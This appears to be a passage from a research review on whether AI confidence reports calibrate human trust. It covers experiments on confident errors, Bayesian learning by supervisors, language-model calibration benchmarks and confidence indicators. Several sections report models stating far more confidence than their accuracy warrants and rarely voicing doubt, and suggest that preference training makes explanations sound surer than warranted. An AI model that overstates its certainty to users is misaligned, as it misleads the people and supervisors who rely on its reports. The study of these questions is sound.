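|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the predictions were right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement with the model | No clear effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switching to the model's answer | No clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Reported trust | No clear effect | 0.10, not clearly above zero | 0.77 |

The model's confidence changed what people believed about its predictions, but its accuracy had more influence on whether they followed it and how much they said they trusted it. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. They also suspect that confidence anchored people's beliefs because both were on the same scale from 0 to 1.

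This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments in which people relied more on a model when its confidence was high. Each participant here saw confidence that was either always fairly low or always high, so they had little opportunity to use it to decide when to rely on the model. The experiment mostly tests whether people trust a generally confident model more than a generally cautious one.

The large effect of observed accuracy is also somewhat worrying. All participants received the same later predictions, 16 of which were right, yet their trust differed greatly because of a figure based on 20 cases. A model that gets 11 of 20 right could have a true accuracy from about 34% to 74%. Rechkemmer and Yin warn that people may rely too heavily on such small samples and ignore confidence scores that are still useful.

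### The lasting effect of confident errors

A few confident errors can affect people's behaviour long after the machine has gone back to normal. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people saw an AI's answers to 60 made-up questions, along with its confidence in each answer. They decided whether each answer was right, bet up to 10¢ on that decision, then learned the result. For the control group, the AI was right 70% of the time and was usually more confident when it was right. Another group saw ten answers of this kind, then five wrong answers given with at least 70% confidence, then 45 more like the first ten.

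Bets averaged about 5¢ in the group that saw the confident errors and 7¢ in the control group. Seeing five right answers given with low confidence lowered bets less. But after the errors, people earned almost as little per question with the underconfident AI (4.2¢) as with the overconfident one (4.0¢), compared with 5.2¢ in the control group.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors.

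| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five errors, people almost fully regained their ability to judge the AI's answers, but their bets did not recover. A comparison of each person's bets before and after a single error showed no clear effect.

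Dhuliawala and colleagues use bets to measure trust in the AI. But people could bet 10¢ that the AI was wrong, so a low bet indicates doubt about their own judgment of the answer. The bets are therefore a better measure of trust in the AI's stated confidence than of trust in its answers.

The lasting caution was also reasonable for anyone who counted every result equally. By question 40, the group with five errors would have seen, on average, about nine right answers with at least 70% confidence, as well as the five wrong ones, so high-confidence answers had been right only about 65% of the time. By question 60, the figure would have risen to about 74%. However, someone who noticed that the errors came in a single run might have decided that the problem was over.

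Mistrust also spread from one type of question to another. When the confident errors occurred only in maths questions or only in trivia questions, bets fell by 0.94¢ on the type with the errors and by 0.53¢ on the other. A robot that is badly overconfident on gravel may therefore lose some of its supervisor's trust on paved roads, even though its reports are accurate there.

### How many results does a supervisor need?

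Suppose a supervisor knows that runs rated "good" succeed either 80% or 60% of the time, and considers both equally likely. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. Each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, which halves them. After eight successes and two failures, the odds are

$$\left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^8\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^2\approx2.5$$

This gives a 71% chance that the true rate is 80%. Even a record of exactly 80% over ten runs leaves considerable doubt.

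The next table shows how often she would be wrong if she watched a fixed number of runs and chose the more likely rate.

| Runs | Successes needed to choose 80% | Error if the true rate is 60% | Error if the true rate is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 34% | 26% |
| 10 | 8 | 17% | 32% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 20% |
| 40 | 29 | 7% | 9% |
| 50 | 36 | 5% | 6% |

She needs about 50 results, all from runs the robot rated "good", to be right roughly 95% of the time. If the robot rates one run in five "good", she has to wait for about 250 runs.

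People may also learn more slowly than this calculation assumes. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people to estimate an AI's accuracy after each of 30 results, ten in each of three tasks. They compared the estimates with Bayes' rule, which here gives the same weighted average as the earlier model of first impressions. Participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule prescribes. For example, if a first impression of 0.50 counts for as much as 10 runs, a supervisor who sees 32 successes in 40 runs should raise her estimate to 0.74, but moving half as far would take her only to 0.62. Participants also carried their opinions from one task to the next. A person whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher, even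 though the AI's accuracy differed greatly between tasks.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the data behind this average and found that people left their stated estimate unchanged after 67% of results. When they did change it, they moved it about as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. Where the estimate stayed the same, some people may have ignored the result, while others may have changed their minds too slightly to move the slider.

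Learning is even slower when failures are rare. If one robot fails on 1% of its runs and another on 2%, the better one has a 61% chance of completing 50 runs without a failure and the worse one has a 36% chance, so a clean record is only weak evidence of which robot it is. Telling them apart with about 95% accuracy would take roughly 1,500 runs.

Delayed results let mistakes accumulate. A supervisor who approves ten runs a day and first hears about damaged parcels a month later will already have approved about 300 runs. Jones and colleagues add that some questions never get a definite answer, and that real results are often ambiguous because they depend on more than the advice. For example, a parcel may arrive late because of the robot or because somebody left a gate locked.

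A supervisor who cancels every run that the robot rates "bad" also never finds out how many would have succeeded. She can learn from failures after "good" reports that the robot is overconfident, but she can't learn that it is underconfident unless she sometimes approves a "bad" run or tests one in a simulator. Participants in the dot experiment didn't have this problem because they saw the result whether or not they accepted the AI's answer.

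### When every group sees the results

In the delivery experiment, the groups may have ended with similar trust because they all saw the delivery results, not because of the reports. Even without reports, a dispatcher who saw the results of all 40 deliveries could distinguish a truck that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time more than nine times in ten.

Slow learning weakens this explanation somewhat. In the earlier example, 40 results reduced a presence effect of 0.25 to 0.05. If people update only half as much as Bayes' rule requires, the remaining difference is 0.15. With a standard deviation of 0.25, that is a *d* of 0.6, which is not small. A small final difference is therefore somewhat better evidence against a large presence effect than it would be under the simple model, but it doesn't show that the reports calibrated anyone's trust.

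Experimenters could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking about trust after the first report but before the first result. They could also withhold results from a random half of each group, as Jones and colleagues did. If the reports affect trust only among people who see no results, then seeing results probably makes the groups' levels of trust more similar.

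## Does the confidence that language models express calibrate their users?

People tend to trust a language model's answer more when the model sounds confident. Its expressed confidence therefore calibrates their trust only if it sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong, and often it doesn't. A robot's report comes from a fixed procedure that simulates the run, scores the results and picks one of five labels. A language model may express confidence in its wording ("I'm fairly sure"), as a number ("85% confident"), or through a separate indicator beside the answer. It may also answer without stating its confidence, leaving the reader to judge it from the tone.

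Language models also have an internal measure of confidence, which users rarely see. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the probability of that letter is a rough measure of the model's confidence in the answer.

These measures can differ for the same action. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece in words and an AI model picks it out from 24 pieces. GPT-4.1, by now an old model, picked the right piece on 53% of 554 turns. Its token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%. When asked separately to divide its belief among all the pieces, it assigned an average of 55% to the piece it had picked. It seldom told its partner about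 any doubt, and in a replay of these turns it asked for clarification only 3.5% of the time.

A designer who wants a model's wording to match its internal confidence therefore has to choose which measure of that confidence to use. Here the stated belief was right on average, but neither measure separated right placements from wrong ones well.

### How accurate is the confidence that models state?

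Researchers usually measure how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. An error of 0.10 means confidence differs from accuracy by an average of 10 percentage points.

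In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the error ranged from 0.067 for one version of GPT-5 to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so users can't assume that one model's "90%" means the same as another's. Newer models often did better. Claude Sonnet's error fell from 0.169 in version 4 to 0.110 in version 4.5 and 0.096 in version 4.6. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that when GPT, Claude and Gemini models judged other text, the newer ones' judgements agreed better with their stated confidence, though a model can be consistent in this way and still be wrong.

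Results from August and September 2026 are mixed. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on financial documents and on charts. On the documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Fable 5 was close to calibrated when it had only the relevant documents, and mildly overconfident when it had to find them among irrelevant ones. On the much easier charts, GPT-5.6 Sol again stated about 98% and was right 97% of the time, while Fable 5 stated 89% and was also right 97% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol looks well calibrated on the charts partly because it was nearly always right. (Some of Sánchez's comparisons depend on an imperfect automatic grader.)

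Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, ran a test closer to a robot's report, because the model predicted its success before it started. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, then tried to settle them. On the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average forecast was 62%, and it settled nine (10%). Its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time.

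The forecasts were still somewhat informative. The model settled 3 of the 8 problems it gave a probability of 80–89%, but only 2 of the 42 it gave 50–59%. A mathematician could use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to estimate how many the model would settle. The results probably exaggerate the model's overconfidence, because it chose problems that it rated highly, and such a list will include many that it overrated.

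### The confidence people assume before they see a report

People may see a machine as confident even when it reports no confidence. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, asked people to watch an agent make a series of choices, such as which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern, and to rate how confident it seemed. The agent was presented as either a person or a robot. The same statistical rules generated both agents' choices and response times, so their performance was equivalent.

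On a scale from 0 to 100, people gave the robot an average of 54 and the person an average of 46. The difference persisted when the agent was a "computer algorithm" with no picture (57 versus 48) and shrank when the task was to say which of two countries had the larger population (63 versus 59). People were also more willing to change their own answers on the advice of an algorithm. There was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

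Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people assume machines are better at some tasks, and tested this with two algorithms. Participants first watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and the other get 54% right. The algorithms then performed equally well, but people still rated the first as more confident (59, compared with 55 for the second). Beliefs about accuracy therefore affect how confident a machine seems, even when it has expressed no confidence.

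Supervisors in the control group, who see no report, may already assume that the machine is confident. The experiment would then compare stated confidence with assumed confidence. A "good" label may add little because supervisors expected it, and a "fair" one may lower their trust.

The ratings, though, concern how sure the agent seemed and do not directly measure initial trust. They correlated only weakly with how trustworthy people found the agent (*r* = 0.23 in the first experiment). The gap between robot and person was also largest early on and narrowed as people watched.

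### The gap between what models know and what users think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared users' confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. Steyvers summarized the problem as a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know" (UC Irvine, 2025).

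The study involved 301 people and three models that are now obsolete. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Each participant read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, the model's internal confidence was the token probability of the chosen letter. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

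The calibration gap is the difference between the users' calibration error and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference between their areas under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
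| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: users, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: users, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: users, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: users, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, users could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence contained useful information about which were right. Users also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain some of that overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover the full range of model confidence, so GPT-4o mini got only 63% of them right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. A user who expected the model's usual accuracy would have overestimated how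 well it did on these questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain why users were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

To test the effect of wording, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Each question appeared about equally often in every version, whatever the model's internal confidence, so the wording was much like the random reports in the robot experiment. The surer the model sounded, the more confident people were in its answer.

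Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matches its internal confidence by discarding every rating where they didn't match. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of "not sure" wording when internal confidence was at most 65%, "sure" when it was above 75%, and "somewhat sure" in between. This filtering closed about 71% of the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o mini, users' calibration error fell below the model's own. The discrimination gaps shrank by 35% to 65%.

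People had followed the wording even when it was unrelated to correctness, so most of this improvement must come from that same tendency. The gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average gains across all the cut-offs they tried were a little over half as large. However, nobody in the experiment used a model whose wording was consistently accurate, and people might follow such a model more closely once they had learned that it was accurate.

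Better calibration did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. As in the earlier income-prediction experiment, knowing that a machine's answer is doubtful doesn't help people who have no better answer.

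### Why longer explanations reassure people

Longer explanations by themselves made people more confident in GPT-3.5's answers. Confidence was lowest when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was, in about nine words. It was higher with short explanations (a median of 34 words) and highest with long ones (a median of 115). The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. Length couldn't have made the answers more accurate either, because the model had chosen its answer before writing the explanation.

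This resembles a presence effect, but not a pure one, because a long explanation contains reasons as well as words, and even the briefest version included a confidence statement. Still, the reasons seem to have helped people's judgement about as much as the empty explanations described earlier did.

A robot's one-line report is always the same length, so length can't make users trust one run more than another. But a chatbot's answers vary in length, and if a model writes more when a question is hard, the extra text could raise users' trust just when the answer is most likely to be wrong.

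Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations might sound surer than its internal confidence warrants. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. Once a model has given an answer, it may also write whatever text makes that answer most likely, which would usually be an argument for it. They did not test either suggestion.

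### What happens when the doubt is in the wrong place?

Poelitz and colleagues tested this with recordings of the puzzle. In their study, 210 people played the human partner, read the AI's messages, and decided whether to accept its placements. Only about 36% of the placements were right. One group saw the AI's original messages. For the others, the researchers revealed the board or added a precise description of the piece the AI had placed, sometimes with an expression of doubt.

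The table gives the results, with sensitivity (*d′*) calculated from the average acceptance rates.

| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | *d′* | How confident the AI seemed (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 0.0 | 86 |
| Message and description | 79% | 57% | 0.6 | 86 |
| Description, with doubt added only to errors | 74% | 36% | 1.0 | 59 |
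| Description, with doubt based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 0.3 | 57 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 0.9 | 83 |

The original messages did not indicate which placements were wrong, but the AI seemed very confident, and participants on average put the chance that it was right at 78 out of 100. This is an example of the confidence people assume when a machine expresses no doubt.

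In the third group, the researchers used the correct solutions to add doubt to about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. A real system couldn't do this because it wouldn't have the correct solutions. In the fourth group, they added doubt whenever the model's stated belief was spread widely enough over the pieces. Of the 42 placements this flagged, 29 (69%) were wrong, only slightly more than the 64% among all placements. On these recordings, the model's stated belief had an AUC of 0.5, so it was no better than chance at distinguishing right placements from wrong ones.

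The AI seemed about equally unsure whether its doubt reflected the model's own uncertainty or was added only to errors, and people followed both kinds of doubt. When the AI expressed doubt about a correct placement because the model was uncertain, participants accepted the placement 49% of the time, compared with 87% for the same placements without the doubt. Poelitz and colleagues warn that such poorly targeted doubt can do more harm than good. The evidence for harm is suggestive at best, because acceptance and discrimination did not differ significantly from those in the group that saw only the description. But doubt based on the model's own uncertainty clearly worked less well than doubt added only to errors.

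The description by itself helped without changing how confident the AI seemed. People could compare the piece the AI described with the one they had asked for and catch some of the errors themselves. This kind of ability tracking doesn't depend on how accurate the AI's self-assessment is.

Newer models may share the weakness in self-assessment. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 all expressed more uncertainty when instructions were vague. Adding look-alike pieces to the board caused many more errors but barely changed the uncertainty the models expressed. They tended to switch to a look-alike and express almost as much confidence in it as they had in the right piece.

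### Do confidence indicators make people check less?

An indicator beside the answer does not change the model's wording, but it can mislead in the same way. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 American adults each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medication. The answer was either right or wrong, and came with no indicator, with source icons, or with one of four indicators of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage. The confidence level did not depend on whether the answer was right. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether it was right, and rated it again.

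Before they knew whether the answer was right, people who saw high confidence rated its accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by almost the same amount, so the arbitrary confidence level affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did. The type of indicator also made little difference. Labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages (*d* = 0.13 and 0.16), but no type differed significantly from having no indicator.

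That makes it unlikely that simply showing a confidence indicator has a large effect. Judging by the published statistics, about 1,000 people saw each type of indicator and 500 saw none. Samples of that size would detect an effect of *d* = 0.15 about 80% of the time, before correcting for multiple comparisons. A smaller effect is possible, and low-confidence indicators may have offset some of the reassurance of seeing an indicator at all.

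Once people learned whether an answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust, but the difference between right and wrong answers was very large (*d* = 1.94). Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high confidence and 0.41 after low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors are especially harmful and suggest that indicators should err on the side of caution. But people had initially thought the high-confidence answers more accurate, so their trust had further to fall, and the larger drop doesn't prove that they ended up trusting the chatbot less.

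Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people about what an indicator meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or how closely it followed its source. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", so she wouldn't need to. A reader like her would treat an estimate as proof that someone had checked the answer. But she was only one of eight, and the large experiment did not measure whether people checked answers themselves.

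*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) measured whether the uncertainty shown with a model's answers calibrates its users. The study gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to agree. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on uncertain words.

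| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Final accuracy | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Confidence in own answer, from 1 to 5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Shading individual words raised overall agreement from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, which is the pattern of a presence effect. Since half the answers were wrong, the gains and losses cancelled out and accuracy did not improve.

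The diagram of reasoning steps didn't increase agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. That is risky because an outside source can expose errors that the model didn't detect and the diagram therefore couldn't show. Accuracy was still about the same in both groups, perhaps because checking didn't help much on such hard questions. One participant who described checking carefully and feeling very confident got only half of the questions right.

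The three displays differed in more than their level of detail. The word shading used token probabilities, while the other two used numbers the model stated. The diagram also set out arguments for and against the answer. Any of these differences could have affected how much people agreed or checked.
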